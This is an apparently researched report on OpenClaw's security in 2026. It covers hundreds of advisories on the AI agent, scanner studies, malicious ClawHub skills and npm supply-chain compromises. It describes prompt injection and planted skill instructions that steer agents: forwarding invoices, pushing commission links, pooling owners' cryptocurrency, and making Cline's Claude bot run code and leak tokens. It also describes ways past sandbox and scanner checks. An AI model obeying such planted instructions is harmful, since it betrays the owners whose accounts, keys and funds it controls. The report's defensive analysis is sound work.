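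OpenClaw's 41% publication rate is high compared with curl's. The rates aren't strictly comparable, because OpenClaw sometimes issues advisories for minor hardening work, but the difference suggests that worthless reports were only part of OpenClaw's problem. Its code was a few months old and contained many real flaws that researchers could find quickly.

AI was already good at finding vulnerabilities. Both companies that discovered the January flaw used automated tools, and Fort credits AISLE's system with 15 of the 73 advisories published by mid-February. One was critical. The voice-call plugin accepted callers with no caller ID, so an anonymous caller could reach the agent and its tools. Most of the others also involved a failure to check who was allowed to do something.

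The shortage is now of people who can verify the findings. In October, Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reported more than 29,000 candidate flaws from six months of scanning important projects. Anthropic's staff had reviewed about 6,000 of them. The company now offers to send its models' reports, without human review, to projects that ask for them. Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* (2026) says the service is for projects that can already keep up with verified reports of serious flaws, and that new projects usually don't qualify. For both reasons, OpenClaw would have been a poor candidate in its first months.

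### Who does the triage

Steinberger no longer handles the reports alone. Most of the maintainers who joined him have other jobs, according to his May post. NVIDIA lent engineers who review reports and strengthen the code. Tencent added full-time maintainers and direct contact with its security team. OpenAI provided Codex Security, a tool that looks for flaws and proposes fixes. The OpenClaw Foundation also now has a full-time team.

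Vincent Koc, one of its members, got involved by reporting flaws. The GitHub account vincentkoc came second in AISLE's February ranking, with nine advisories. Koc told GitHub that he had turned to security because Steinberger was ignoring him. He is now the foundation's chief architect.

Automated tools do some of the work. A program called ClawSweeper sorts public issues and proposed code changes, and scanners check new code before it enters the project. Steinberger said people still had to read vulnerability reports carefully, even those an agent had clearly written, because no automated system could yet settle every case. Sally O'Malley, a maintainer who works at Red Hat, told GitHub that colleagues sometimes announce on the team's channel that they are taking a few hours off.

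## Why the same kinds of flaw kept returning in OpenClaw's code

Many of the flaws that researchers reported in OpenClaw's first six months resembled flaws the maintainers had already fixed. The maintainers would correct a chat adapter that admitted strangers because of their display names, and another adapter would turn out to have the same fault. Security debt persists in this way because fixing one flaw leaves similar ones in the program until somebody looks for them.

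### How Steinberger wrote and checked the code

Steinberger worked very fast, using AI coding agents to build OpenClaw. Mofibo's *The creator of Clawd*, a listing for his late-January interview with the newsletter The Pragmatic Engineer, reports that he made more than 6,600 commits that month. Some of them may have gone to his other projects. Reading each one for two minutes would have taken about seven hours a day. Versolexis, which carries a transcript of the interview, mentions 600 commits in one day.

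He didn't try to read them all. The interview takes its title from his remark "I ship code I don't read", and on his blog, steipete, he explained why he had stopped reading code and watched it stream by instead. He later qualified this in Lex Fridman's podcast episode *OpenClaw*. "I don't read the boring parts of code," he said, explaining that most software just moves data from one shape to another.

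He relied on automated checks instead. According to Rentier Digital's *7 Counterintuitive Dev Habits From the Creator of OpenClaw*, his agents compiled the code, ran a linter (a program that flags likely mistakes) and ran the full test suite before committing anything. Such checks catch code that doesn't do what its author intended, but they help little when the intended behavior is unsafe. Suwansathit and colleagues found an example in the Telegram adapter, which let owners list permitted senders by username. One test confirmed that the adapter admitted a sender whose username was on the list. When the maintainers later decided that relying on usernames was unsafe, they renamed the test and reversed its expected result.

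About 600 people had contributed code by mid-February, so Steinberger's own habits explain only part of the flaws that followed. The maintainers later added scanners for new code but do not appear to have published figures on what the scanners catch.

### What 470 advisories were about

Suwansathit and colleagues at Texas A&M University sorted their 470 advisories by the part of the system where the vulnerable operation took place, and related each part to the stages of an attack. For representative flaws, they compared the code before and after the fix to see what the developers had assumed.

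The paper compares the full set with an earlier snapshot of 190 advisories, which it dates only to February. Its timeline has 73 advisories by 16 February and 223 by the end of the month, so the snapshot must have been taken between those dates.

| Part of the system | February snapshot | By 15 April | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gateway connections | 40 | 121 | 81 |
| Chat channels | 35 | 119 | 84 |
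| Command policy | 46 | 77 | 31 |
| Tools (files, browser and others) | 40 | 69 | 29 |
| Sandbox container | 17 | 39 | 22 |
| Plugins and skills | 7 | 28 | 21 |
| Model's context | 5 | 11 | 6 |
| Operating system, model provider, messages between agents | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Total | 190 | 470 | 280 |

The command policy, which decides whether a shell command may run, had the most advisories in February. By April the gateway and the chat channels had overtaken it and together made up just over half the total. The gateway also had the most serious flaws, with seven rated critical and 47 high. Those made up 45% of its advisories, compared with about a third in a similar set of 446 that another research team assembled. The sandbox's share was nearly as high, with 16 of its 39 advisories rated critical or high.

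These counts partly reflect where researchers chose to look. Someone who finds a mistake in one chat adapter can check the other 14 for it and file several reports in an afternoon. The paper gives no measure of how consistently its authors sorted the advisories. Its detailed sections also still use the February numbers, so its analysis of chat channels, for example, breaks down 35 advisories rather than 119.

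Akhond, Khatun and Uddin (2026) reached a similar conclusion in *Then there's prompt injection, a malicious email...* without relying on published advisories. They examined 180 security issues from OpenClaw's public tracker and 162 Reddit posts, and assigned 521 labels from a standard catalogue of software weaknesses, most often for faulty access control, exposure of sensitive data, injection and unsafe execution. They concluded that the problems were recurring failures at the boundary between trusted and untrusted input, not isolated bugs. They did not confirm that anyone could exploit the reported weaknesses, so their labels are weaker evidence about the code than the patches are.

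### Judging a command by its text

The command policy compares the text of a shell command with the allowlist, but the shell then reads the same text under its own rules, which have many exceptions. If the two readings differ, the policy can approve one command while the machine runs another.

The maintainers fixed three flaws of this kind between 22 and 24 February:

- **Joined lines.** A shell can join two lines into one before running them. The policy handled the join differently and could miss a command inside quoted text. It now refuses any command that contains such a join.
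- **Programs that contain other programs.** BusyBox and Toybox each pack many small tools, including a shell, into one program. If an owner chose to always allow a command that used one of them, OpenClaw could save permission for the whole bundle. It now works out which tool the command will run, and saves no permission if it can't.
- **Shortened options.** Many Unix tools accept abbreviated option names. OpenClaw banned some risky options by their full names and let unfamiliar ones through. It now expands abbreviations and refuses any option that is unknown or ambiguous.

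Researchers reported these flaws as separate bugs, and developers fixed them in separate commits. Each fix made the command policy parse text more like the shell in one respect, but the two programs still parsed the same text independently. Advisories about the command policy rose from 46 in the February snapshot to 77 by mid-April. Their share of all advisories fell from 24% to 16% because those about other parts of the system increased faster.

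Suwansathit and colleagues attribute these flaws to a single premise, that the text of a command reveals what it will do. They examined only three of the patches closely, so some of the flaws in the 31 later advisories may have had other causes. Some may also predate February. Either way, the February fixes had not removed the underlying problem.

The paper suggests two remedies. The policy could fully model the shell's behavior, which would be a large job and would need updating as tools change. Or OpenClaw could run approved programs directly, without a shell to interpret the command a second time. The second design is safer, but commands that chain several programs usually need a shell, so owners would have to give up some of them or approve them one by one.

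### Identifying senders by details they can change

In the February snapshot, 13 of the 35 chat-channel advisories came from adapters that checked the allowlist against a detail the user can change, such as a display name. The affected services included Telegram, Discord, Google Chat, Matrix, iMessage and Nextcloud Talk.

The flaw could let in the wrong person even if no one was trying to impersonate an approved user. Telegram users can give up a username, and another person can then claim it. If an owner had listed a friend's username, the next person to hold it would have had the same access to the agent.

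For Nextcloud Talk, the developers deleted the comparison with display names and kept the one with permanent identifiers. The same change was harder for Telegram because many allowlists already contained usernames and would have stopped working. The developers extended Doctor, the maintenance tool, to look up each username and replace it with the account's number.

The mistake recurred because 15 adapters each had their own code for checking senders. They also had separate code for incoming events, and another ten advisories concerned adapters that didn't verify that an event came from the chat service. For the telephone service Twilio, the weaker behavior was an option described in the instructions as "less secure".

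According to Suwansathit and colleagues, one shared identity check would have prevented all 13 flaws. This assumes that whoever wrote the check would have used the permanent identifier. But even if the shared check had been wrong, developers would have had to find and fix the mistake only once. Reviewers would also have known to check whether each new adapter used an identifier assigned by the service or one the user could change.

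These flaws were in the kind of code that Steinberger considered boring. The faulty Nextcloud Talk function is about a dozen lines long and only compares a sender with a list. Anyone reading it would have seen that it checked display names, but they might well have approved it, because the developers had included that check on purpose as a convenience. Reading the code before merging would have helped only if the reviewer was thinking about impostors.

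### Checking trust separately at each layer

A request to OpenClaw passes through several components, and each applied its own rules about what to trust. Suwansathit and colleagues show how this allowed three early flaws to combine. Two were in code that let a request specify any gateway address, to which OpenClaw then sent its access token. The third let anyone who connected with that token change the list of approved commands, because permission to run commands also included permission to decide which commands needed approval.

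Together, the flaws allowed a tool call by the model to run arbitrary commands on the owner's machine, although none of the advisories was rated critical. The developers limited the tool to known gateway addresses and closed the remote route for changing approvals. In the paper's reference list, one of these flaws has the advisory number of the January token flaw, but the description fits CVE-2026-26322, the related tool flaw fixed in version 2026.2.14.

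No single check covered the whole request, including who started it and what it would change. The paper recommends adding one, so that OpenClaw would decide in one place whether to allow a particular action requested by the model, the owner or another agent.

The sandbox had a similar gap. OpenClaw passed container settings to Docker, the program that runs the container, without checking them. A plugin or an altered settings file could therefore have defeated the sandbox by requesting access to Docker's own controls. The fix added 691 lines and removed six. Much of the new code checks settings against a list of forbidden locations on the host, so settings could still expose a sensitive location missing from the list. In April, the maintainers avoided that weakness for gateway settings by replacing the denylist with an allowlist.

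The developers did build a shared mechanism for messages between agents. One OpenClaw session can send a prompt to another, and the receiving session used to store it as if the user had typed it. Each stored message can now carry a label showing whether it came from an outside user, another session or OpenClaw itself. The program uses the label to keep messages from other sessions out of long-term memory. It also gives the model a short note, but the model may still follow the message.

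### The Claw Chain flaws

*Claw Chain*, published by the data-security company Cyera on 15 May 2026, describes four more flaws that an attacker can combine. Cyera reported them to the maintainers in April, and fixes appeared on the 23rd.

| Flaw | Cause | Severity |
|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-44112 | The sandbox checks where a file is, but the location can change before OpenClaw writes to it | 9.6 |
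| CVE-2026-44115 | The command check misses places where the shell inserts stored values, which can include passwords and keys | 8.8 |
| CVE-2026-44118 | OpenClaw accepts a local program's own statement that it acts for the owner | 7.8 |
| CVE-2026-44113 | The file location can also change between the check and a read | 7.7 |

An attacker first needs code running inside the OpenShell sandbox, perhaps through a malicious plugin or prompt injection. The attacker can then use CVE-2026-44113 and CVE-2026-44115 to read files and keys, CVE-2026-44118 to control gateway settings and scheduled tasks, and CVE-2026-44112 to make lasting changes to the host.

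Cyera says an attacker could use three of the flaws in parallel from the same starting point, so the word "chain" is slightly misleading. Fixing one flaw would have left others usable, whereas a single fix would have broken a sequence in which each step depended on the one before.

All four resemble earlier problems. CVE-2026-44115, which came about two months after the three February fixes, is another mismatch between the command policy and the shell. CVE-2026-44118 repeats, in a different component, the chat adapters' mistake of relying on a detail that the sender controls. The two file flaws resemble path flaws in the February snapshot, where OpenClaw checked a location before working out where a link led.

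Cyera estimated that 65,000 or 180,000 OpenClaw servers were visible on the internet, depending on the search engine, but an attacker also needed a way into the sandbox. eSecurity Planet's *OpenClaw Vulnerabilities Could Enable Full AI Agent Takeover* notes that Cyera reported no attacks using the flaws.

### What scanners could have caught before merging

If people can't read every change, a scanner might at least search the code for known dangerous patterns. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes*, tested how well this works on OpenClaw. They began with all 602 advisories published between 31 January and 15 May. For each one, they looked for the commit that fixed the flaw and retrieved the affected files as they stood just before the fix. They dropped 130 advisories because they couldn't identify the fix and 26 because the files contained no JavaScript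 or TypeScript. The remaining 446 form a test set called OpenClawBench.

The team ran two widely used scanners, Semgrep and CodeQL, first with existing rules and then with rules they wrote for agents. They based the new rules only on the 229 advisories from before 1 April and kept the 217 later ones for testing.

| Scanner | Later flaws found with existing rules | With the new rules added |
|---|---|---|
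| Semgrep | 21.7% | 66.8% |
| CodeQL | 13.8% | 75.1% |

Even together, the two scanners with existing rules found only 31.3% of the later flaws. Zhang and colleagues explain that these rules are written to catch mistakes typical of web applications, while an agent loads skills, fetches addresses that the model supplies and opens shells. The gap was widest for flaws in which a program follows a file link to a place it should not reach. Semgrep's existing rules found none of the 15 in the set, and the new rules found 13.

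Semgrep with the new rules found 65.5% of the winter flaws and 66.8% of the spring flaws, while CodeQL found 79.0% and 75.1%. Rules written from the winter flaws worked about as well on the spring ones, which suggests that the later flaws had much the same form.

But the scoring was generous. A scanner got credit for any warning in a file that the fix had changed, even if the warning concerned something else, so a scanner that raises more warnings will get more credit by chance. On OpenClaw's full code in June, CodeQL produced 216 warnings with the existing rules that finished running and 3,756 with the new ones added. One reviewer checked 50 warnings from the two scanners and judged six (12%) correct. The reviewer counted a warning as correct if the code matched the pattern, whether or not an attacker could exploit it.

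The paper's description of its data is also inconsistent. According to the appendix, 365 advisories linked to a fix, which is fewer than the 446 in the test set. This probably affects the result less than the generous scoring does, but anyone reusing the data would need to resolve it.

All six correct warnings came from narrow rules, such as one that looks for a login function that grants access by default. The broadest rules, which react to variable names like "input" or "path", produced only false alarms in the sample. Zhang and colleagues therefore recommend that projects prioritize the narrow rules. These might produce few enough warnings for maintainers to read if they are run on each proposed change. The broad rules would better suit an occasional audit, when someone has time to sort through thousands of results.

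Scanners are particularly poor at finding incomplete denylists. Even with the new rules, Semgrep found 37.5% of them and CodeQL 50%. Incomplete and complete lists look the same in code, so detecting a gap requires knowing what the developers meant to block. This is another reason to prefer allowlists, where a forgotten entry usually blocks something useful and the owner soon notices.

### Debt in AI-written code

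It is harder to establish how much of this came from having AI write the code. Liu, Widyasari and colleagues (2026) conducted the largest study of the question, *Debt Behind the AI Boom*. They collected 302,600 commits from 6,299 public GitHub projects. Each commit's record named one of five AI coding assistants: GitHub Copilot, Claude, Cursor, Gemini or Devin. They ran code-checking tools on the files before and after each commit, counted the problems that appeared on changed lines, and checked whether those problems were still in the latest version.

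They found 484,366 new problems. Most (89.3%) were "code smells", such as unused variables, which make code harder to maintain but don't usually break it. Another 6.0% were likely errors, and 4.7% were security problems. About 9% of commits introduced at least one problem, and 1.7% introduced a security problem. In one Microsoft project, for example, Copilot wrote code that put a name supplied by the user directly into a database query. The maintainer replaced it several weeks later.

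The assistants also cleaned up existing code, removing slightly more code smells than they added, but they introduced about 1.5 security problems for every one they fixed. Of all the problems the team could track, 22.7% were still present in the latest version. Because nearly nine in ten were code smells, that figure is weak evidence of how long security problems last.

Liu and colleagues did not compare AI-written code with code written by people, because developers often use AI without recording it and commits made without AI could not be reliably identified. The results therefore show that AI-written code adds to security debt, but not that it adds more than human programmers would have. Programmers were making mistakes such as trusting display names and misreading shell commands long before coding assistants existed.

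The security count may also be too high. Two of the researchers checked a sample of 99 problems of all types and found that about 86% were real. But the most common security warning, about how programs build file paths, made up 38% of the security total, and Zhang and colleagues' rule for a similar pattern produced only false alarms in their sample of OpenClaw's code.

The speed of AI-assisted work probably matters at least as much for OpenClaw as the quality of each commit. If one commit in 60 introduces a security problem, as the 1.7% figure implies, a developer who makes 6,600 commits in a month would add about 110 problems, while one who makes 200 would add three or four and have far more time to notice them. This is only an illustration, since the study doesn't report on OpenClaw separately and commits vary widely in size.

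### New flaws and old flaws newly found

Zheng and colleagues write that a security audit of three months of OpenClaw versions found an average of three to five new security issues per release, many of them in AI-generated code that had passed automated tests. They do not name the audit, the months or the versions. The passage's only reference is a link to the project's list of commits, which supports a different claim, that OpenClaw received over 1,000 commits a month.

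Published totals allow a rough check of the claim. Rudolph counted 106 releases in 230 days, which implies about 80 by mid-May if the pace was even. At three to five issues each, those releases would have introduced 240 to 400 flaws, but Zhang and colleagues counted 602 advisories published by 15 May. The claim could still be right for later releases if the earliest versions contained a few hundred flaws. It could also be far too low, because nobody knows how many flaws remained undiscovered. The rate is plausible, but there is no good reason to rely on it without the audit.

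The number of advisories doesn't show whether the flaws were new, because an advisory gives the date a flaw was published, not the date it entered the code. The project published 150 advisories between 17 and 28 February. At its usual pace, it would have made five or six releases in that time, so each would have had to introduce at least 25 flaws if all of them were new. It is much more likely that researchers were working through a backlog. The display-name flaw in Nextcloud Talk, for example, had been present through several releases before anyone reported it.

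Most advisories name the version that fixed a flaw and treat every earlier version as affected, so they don't show when the flaw was introduced. OpenClawBench doesn't show this either, because it preserves the code just before each fix. To separate new flaws from old ones, someone would have to trace each vulnerable line through the project's history to the commit that added it, then find the first release that contained it. The history is public, so this is feasible for many of the 446 flaws, but nobody appears to have done it.

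Where maintainers should spend their time depends on when the flaws were introduced. If most dated from the first few months, a thorough audit of existing code would remove many of them, and the number of reports should then fall. If new releases kept adding flaws at a similar rate, an audit would be out of date within weeks, and stricter review of each change would help more. The September audit confirmed 24 more vulnerabilities after months of repairs, but that total alone doesn't show whether they were old or new.

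## Malicious skills on ClawHub, OpenClaw's public marketplace

A complete audit of OpenClaw's own code would not cover the skills that users add to it. Anyone can publish a skill on ClawHub, and in its first weeks the registry required no review before users could install one.

### Why a skill is a software release

*ClawHub Security Signals* (Koc, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) describes an installed skill as part of the agent's effective program. When the skill's description fits the task, the agent loads the skill's full text into the model's context. The model can then follow those instructions using any tool or account the owner has connected. A new version of a skill, written by a stranger, can therefore change the agent's behavior as much as a new version of OpenClaw can.

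Unlike conventional malware, a malicious skill doesn't need code to do damage, because the agent already has the tools and only needs instructions. According to Tencent's *We Scanned 50,000 Skills* (2026), an agent can obey one harmful line of text without running any code from the skill. For example, a skill for sorting mail could include a sentence that tells the agent to forward every invoice to an outside address. An antivirus program would probably find nothing wrong with the skill.

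In spring 2026, Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found a skill called money-radar that offered advice on foreign banks and brokers. It made the agent fetch a product list from the publisher's server before answering any financial question, then recommend products through links that earned the publisher a commission. The publisher could change the list without releasing a new version of the skill. Another skill, letssendit, had agents pool their owners' cryptocurrency in the operator's wallet for a token launch. The operator could buy tokens at the lowest price before allocating any to the agents.

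### Open publishing and the first audits

At first, ClawHub required publishers only to have a GitHub account at least one week old, according to OpenClaw's *ClawHub* (2026), the documentation as of 2 February. Any signed-in user could report a skill, and the registry hid it automatically once more than three people had reported it. Moderators could then restore it, delete it or ban the author. This process depended on users noticing the harm, which is difficult when a skill quietly copies passwords.

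In February, the security company Koi audited all 2,857 skills then on ClawHub and reported 341 as malicious. The Hacker News (2026) and other outlets repeated the figure. The original report is a blog post by Koi (2026), written in the voice of Alex, an OpenClaw agent that the researcher Oren Yomtov used for the audit. According to the post, Yomtov validated every finding.

Koi attributed 335 of the 341 skills to what appeared to be a single campaign, which it named ClawHavoc. The skills had professional-looking documentation that listed another program as a prerequisite. This program was a trojan that recorded keystrokes on Windows, and on Macs it was Atomic Stealer, which collects passwords, browser data and cryptocurrency wallets. Many of the skills posed as cryptocurrency tools, and 29 had names that users might type by mistake when looking for ClawHub's own command-line program.

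Of the other six, three used a fake login tool, two hid a backdoor among hundreds of lines of working code, and one posed as a weather tool while sending the agent's stored keys to an outside address.

The security company Snyk scanned 3,984 skills at about the same time. *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem* (Beurer-Kellner, Kudrinskii and colleagues, 2026) reports that Snyk's staff confirmed 76 malicious payloads by hand. They counted all versions of a skill with the same author and name as one, but counted copies under other names or authors separately.

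| Audit | Skills examined | Skills counted | Meaning of the count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Koi, first audit | 2,857 | 341 (12%) | "Malicious", with no formal definition; the examples install malware, open a backdoor or steal keys |
| Koi, 16 February | Over 10,700 | 824 (about 8%) | As above |
| Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, by hand | 3,984 | 76 (1.9%) | A person confirmed harmful content, such as malware installation or data theft |
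| Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, by scanner | 3,984 | 534 (13.4%) | At least one critical warning, for prompt injection, malicious code or a suspicious download |

Snyk's count of 76 malicious skills is consistent with Koi's 341, because Snyk's team did not have time to review everything its scanner flagged, which makes 76 a minimum. The scanner also flagged suspicious downloads in 10.9% of ClawHub's skills, or roughly 430, and that group probably includes much of the ClawHavoc campaign. Koi's count later more than doubled, but the malicious share of the registry fell because the registry grew even faster. Both companies sell security products, but their reports name many of the skills, so other researchers could check them.

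Beurer-Kellner and colleagues also distinguish malicious skills from vulnerable ones, which an honest author may have written carelessly. They give the skill for Moltbook, a social network for agents, as an example of risky design. It told each agent to check the site every few hours for new instructions, so whoever controlled the site could have redirected all of its users' agents, though the report does not allege that anyone did.

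Snyk's scanner raised no critical warnings on the 100 most popular skills at another marketplace, skills.sh. This suggests that false alarms are rare, but the true rate could still be as high as about 3%, which would mean 120 false alarms on a registry of 4,000 skills. Popular skills are also likely to be cleaner than average.

### From submission to verdict

ClawHub first responded by adding VirusTotal, a service that runs files through many antivirus programs. It later added an AI agent that looked for harmful instructions. In June, OpenClaw announced a fuller process built with the chip company NVIDIA and said that every skill would pass through it before publication:

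1. **Submit.** The author uploads the skill or links to its source.
2. **Scan.** Three scanners examine the package: VirusTotal, OpenClaw's static analysis, and NVIDIA's SkillSpector.
3. **Evaluate.** ClawScan, the registry's auditing system, gives the three results to an AI agent, along with the skill's origin and moderation history. The agent returns a single verdict of clean, suspicious or malicious.
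4. **Write the skill card.** ClawHub attaches a record of who published the skill, where it came from, what it can do and what ClawScan found. The registry checks these details itself instead of copying the author's description.
5. **Sign.** This step was only a proposal when Koc and colleagues described the process.
6. **List.** The skill appears in the public catalog.

ClawHub blocks downloads of skills with a malicious verdict. Suspicious skills can remain available, with the findings shown to users. A SkillSpector warning alone cannot block a skill.

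NVIDIA already signs the skills in its catalogue with a signature that covers every file. A ClawHub signature could let a user's computer confirm that the files it received are the ones the registry approved. It would not show that the files are safe, since the registry could sign a harmful skill that its scanners missed.

OpenClaw's installation process has also had weaknesses. GitLab's *GHSA-3vvq-q2qc-7rmp* (2026) describes how OpenClaw could install plugins from ClawHub without enforcing a check that the files were intact. GCVE's *CVE-2026-41377* (2026) describes a related flaw in which OpenClaw showed a warning but still let the owner install a plugin if its security scan failed to run properly. Version 2026.3.31 fixed this second flaw.

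### What three scanners flagged

Koc and colleagues studied the latest public version of each of the 67,453 skills in a copy of the registry from 31 May 2026. Two of the six authors work for the OpenClaw Foundation and four for NVIDIA, so they were assessing their own organizations' tools.

| Scanner | What it looks for | Skills flagged | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| VirusTotal | Known malware and disreputable web addresses, using about 70 outside services | 5,225 (7.7%) | Harmful instructions and excessive permissions |
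| Static analysis | Risky patterns in code and text, such as exposed passwords or commands that delete files | 4,434 (6.6%) | The skill's purpose, and whether the user would expect the behavior |
| SkillSpector | Hidden instructions, broad permissions, and behavior that doesn't match the description | 32,856 (48.7%) | Known malware and what the skill does when it runs |

In the study, 35,600 skills were flagged by at least one of the three scanners, but only 468 were flagged by all three. Those 468 make up 0.69% of all the skills studied and 1.31% of the flagged ones. Most flagged skills (81.9%) were flagged by only one scanner.

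Static analysis and SkillSpector overlapped more than any other pair of scanners in the study, with both flagging 10.4% of the skills that either flagged. OpenClaw concluded in its announcement that the scanners' results "barely overlap at all".

This overstates the disagreement for two of the three pairs. SkillSpector flagged more than seven times as many skills as static analysis, so their overlap could not have exceeded 13.5% even if SkillSpector had flagged everything that static analysis did. It flagged 3,511 of static analysis's 4,434 skills, or 79%, and 63% of VirusTotal's. Since SkillSpector flagged nearly half the registry, about 49% would be expected by chance in each case. The two narrower scanners had much less in common, with VirusTotal flagging only 13% of the skills that static analysis did.

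Two scanners can disagree without either being wrong, because they check different things. The study describes a skill that uses the login from the user's desktop app to copy meeting notes to the user's computer. SkillSpector gave it a risk score of 100, which correctly reflected how much access the skill has, but ClawScan rated it clean because the description openly explains what the skill does. In another case, ClawScan rated a well-known maintainer's TV remote skill suspicious because the description did not properly disclose that commands could also arrive through Telegram.

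The final verdicts show a similar division of labor:

| Verdict | Skills | Flagged by VirusTotal | Flagged by SkillSpector | Flagged by no scanner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 41,743 | 4.4% | 32.7% | 63.4% |
| Suspicious | 25,504 | 12.7% | 75.3% | 20.9% |
| Malicious | 206 | 72.8% | 6.8% | 24.3% |

SkillSpector flagged malicious skills much less often than clean ones. Koc and colleagues explain that malware usually sits in code or files that SkillSpector does not fully inspect. Missing results may also have contributed, because they count a scan with no result as "not flagged" and SkillSpector had no usable result for 1,247 skills. They don't break these down by verdict, so some of the 192 malicious skills counted as "not flagged" may never have had a completed scan.

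None of this shows how accurate any scanner is. The verdicts come from an AI model that sees the scanners' results, and people have not checked most of its verdicts. SkillSpector also uses a language model, so it and ClawScan could make the same mistakes. Koc and colleagues say they measured agreement, not correctness. They propose estimating error rates by having people label a sample of disputed skills.

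The 206 malicious verdicts can't be compared directly with Koi's 824, because ClawHub had removed many of the earlier skills by May and used a different method to judge the rest.

### The cost of false alarms

A wrong flag can drive users away from an honest author's work, and reversing it takes up moderators' time. In its early May post on security, OpenClaw reported closing more than 700 moderation issues on ClawHub in a month. About 460 of them, nearly two-thirds, were requests for a new scan from authors whose work the automated system had wrongly marked as suspicious.

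These figures predate the June process, so they don't measure how well it works. They also leave out authors who never appealed. By the end of May, more than 25,000 skills had a suspicious verdict, far more than the number of appeals in a month. Some authors may have accepted the label, missed it, or stopped maintaining the skill.

Unit 42 found five harmful skills that ClawHub had not blocked between February and May, including money-radar and letssendit. Two others posed as assistants for stock traders and used the same kind of fake requirement as ClawHavoc. ClawHub's automated audit had passed one and given no verdict on the other.

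The fifth skill hid its harmful command in a file with 22 megabytes of filler, since many scanners skip very large files. Another security company had disclosed it in March, but users could still download it in mid-May. ClawHub deleted all five after Unit 42 reported them. Palo Alto Networks sells competing protection and now also offers Koi's product, so the two companies' findings are not fully independent.

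Making a scanner stricter usually catches more harmful skills but also flags more harmless ones. As an invented example, suppose a registry receives 10,000 skills, 100 of them harmful, and a moderator spends ten minutes on each flag.

| | Strict setting | Lenient setting |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful skills caught | 95 | 70 |
| Harmful skills missed | 5 | 30 |
| Honest skills flagged | 990 | 99 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 9% | 41% |
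| Time to review all flags | 181 hours | 28 hours |

The strict setting catches 25 more harmful skills and flags 891 more harmless ones, or about 36 false alarms for each extra catch. That might be worthwhile if a flag only delays publication by an hour and the extra skills it catches would empty people's bank accounts. It would be harder to justify if each flag removed a skill for a week.

ClawHub reduces the conflict by blocking only the skills it considers malicious and labelling less certain cases as suspicious. But 37.8% of skills in the May snapshot were labelled suspicious, and users who see warnings that often may stop reading them.

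### The registry in autumn 2026

ClawHub was still open to publishing in late November 2026 but had become stricter with repeat offenders, according to OpenClaw's *Moderation and Account Safety*. The registry checks publishers daily for signs of abuse and can send an automatic warning when the signs are strong. If a publisher's account still exceeds the threshold after the warning's deadline, ClawHub may penalize it automatically. Weaker signs do not trigger automatic penalties, and publishers can appeal.

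The labels had changed too. OpenClaw's *Security Audits* lists the main results as pass, review, warn and malicious, with a separate risk level for how much power a skill has. A skill that posts to the user's accounts might show "review" and medium risk even though nothing is wrong with it. SkillSpector's warnings had often meant that a skill could do a lot of damage if something went wrong, and the separate rating makes this clearer.

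Tencent's scanner, A.I.G, now examines skills alongside SkillSpector, and ClawScan still makes the final decision. VirusTotal no longer appears among the results on the audit page. ClawHub had already reduced it to a "telemetry-only signal" by 18 May, according to the release notes *0.16.0* (2026). This presumably means that a VirusTotal result could no longer block a skill by itself. ClawHub may still run VirusTotal in the background. If it doesn't, it has dropped the scanner that most often flagged the skills that received malicious verdicts in May.

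A.I.G cannot read compiled Python files, so until Tencent releases a fix, ClawHub rejects any skill that contains them. This will turn away some honest authors, but it is safer than the earlier plugin installer, which let owners continue after a failed scan. OpenClaw's engineers were also investigating scans that timed out, including one of a skill with a single file under 8 kilobytes.

Outsiders can now test part of the process because OpenClaw released the scanning program in July as *ClawScan* (2026). The program can also compare scanners on shared sets of test skills. Its instructions use a sample from Trail of Bits that is described as a spreadsheet summarizer but also prints the computer's environment variables, where programs often keep passwords and keys.

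Package names can mislead users even when a scan works properly. In June, *Scope Squatting on ClawHub Exposes AI Supply Chain Risks* (Underhill, 2026) reported that outside publishers were using official-looking package names. ClawHub now has a process for name disputes. Since the August release, OpenClaw has also recorded the publisher, version, scan result and source for each installation, so users can check them later.

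A skill can also become harmful after people start to trust it. TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* reported in August that attackers had copied existing skills and later added code to steal passwords. One family of these skills had 1.7 million downloads, though Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that publishers can inflate download counts. ClawHub scans every new version, so it may catch such changes, but not when a skill fetches new instructions from its publisher's server, as money-radar did, because the version on ClawHub stays the same.

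Other marketplaces have similar problems. *A fake AI agent skill passed every security scanner* (Constantin, 2026) describes a test in which the security company AIR got a harmless fake skill past scanners from Cisco and NVIDIA. AIR said the skill reached 26,000 agents. A scanner should pass a harmless skill, so the test is better evidence of how widely an unknown publisher's skill can spread than of how often scanners miss real threats.

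According to ThreatRoundup's *Fake ‘Improved’ Claude Skills Are Planting a Windows Trojan* (2026), AIR found in November that skills.sh was still listing a skill that installed malware and had passed three independent audits.

OpenClaw does not appear to have published a newer count of malicious skills than the May snapshot, or the human-checked sample that Koc and colleagues proposed. Without that sample, nobody outside the project can tell whether the changes since June have reduced missed threats, false alarms or both.

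## Hijacked npm packages and the failed OpenClaw releases of April 2026

ClawHub's scans cover skills and plugins, but not OpenClaw itself or the many outside packages that npm installs with it. In February and March 2026, attackers used stolen credentials to publish altered versions of two popular npm packages. One installed OpenClaw on developers' computers without asking. The other carried malware that ran on some machines during OpenClaw installations.

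Both intruders relied on code that runs during installation. An npm package can include a postinstall script, which npm runs right after installing the package. Developers use these scripts for ordinary jobs such as compiling part of a program for the user's machine. The script runs with the user's permissions before the user opens the program. npm also runs the scripts of every package the program depends on, so a user can run code from a package they have never heard of.

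### An unauthorized release of Cline installed OpenClaw

Cline is an open-source AI coding assistant. On 17 February 2026, an intruder published version 2.3.0 of its command-line program with a postinstall script that installed the latest version of OpenClaw. Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026) traces the theft of the publishing credential to an automated tool that sorted bug reports.

Cline's developers had set up the helper on 21 December 2025. Whenever someone opened an issue on GitHub, Claude read it and responded, and it could run shell commands. Anyone with a GitHub account could therefore use prompt injection to make Claude run code. The helper had few permissions of its own, but it shared a cache of build files with the job that published Cline's nightly test versions. An attacker could alter the cached files to run code in the nightly job and steal its publishing tokens.

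The nightly tokens could also publish regular versions. npm ties a token to a package, and Cline used the same package for both, as Adnan Khan (2026), in *Clinejection*, explains. Khan, the security researcher who found the flaw, recommended a separate package and separate credentials for test versions. He struggled to get an answer from the company:

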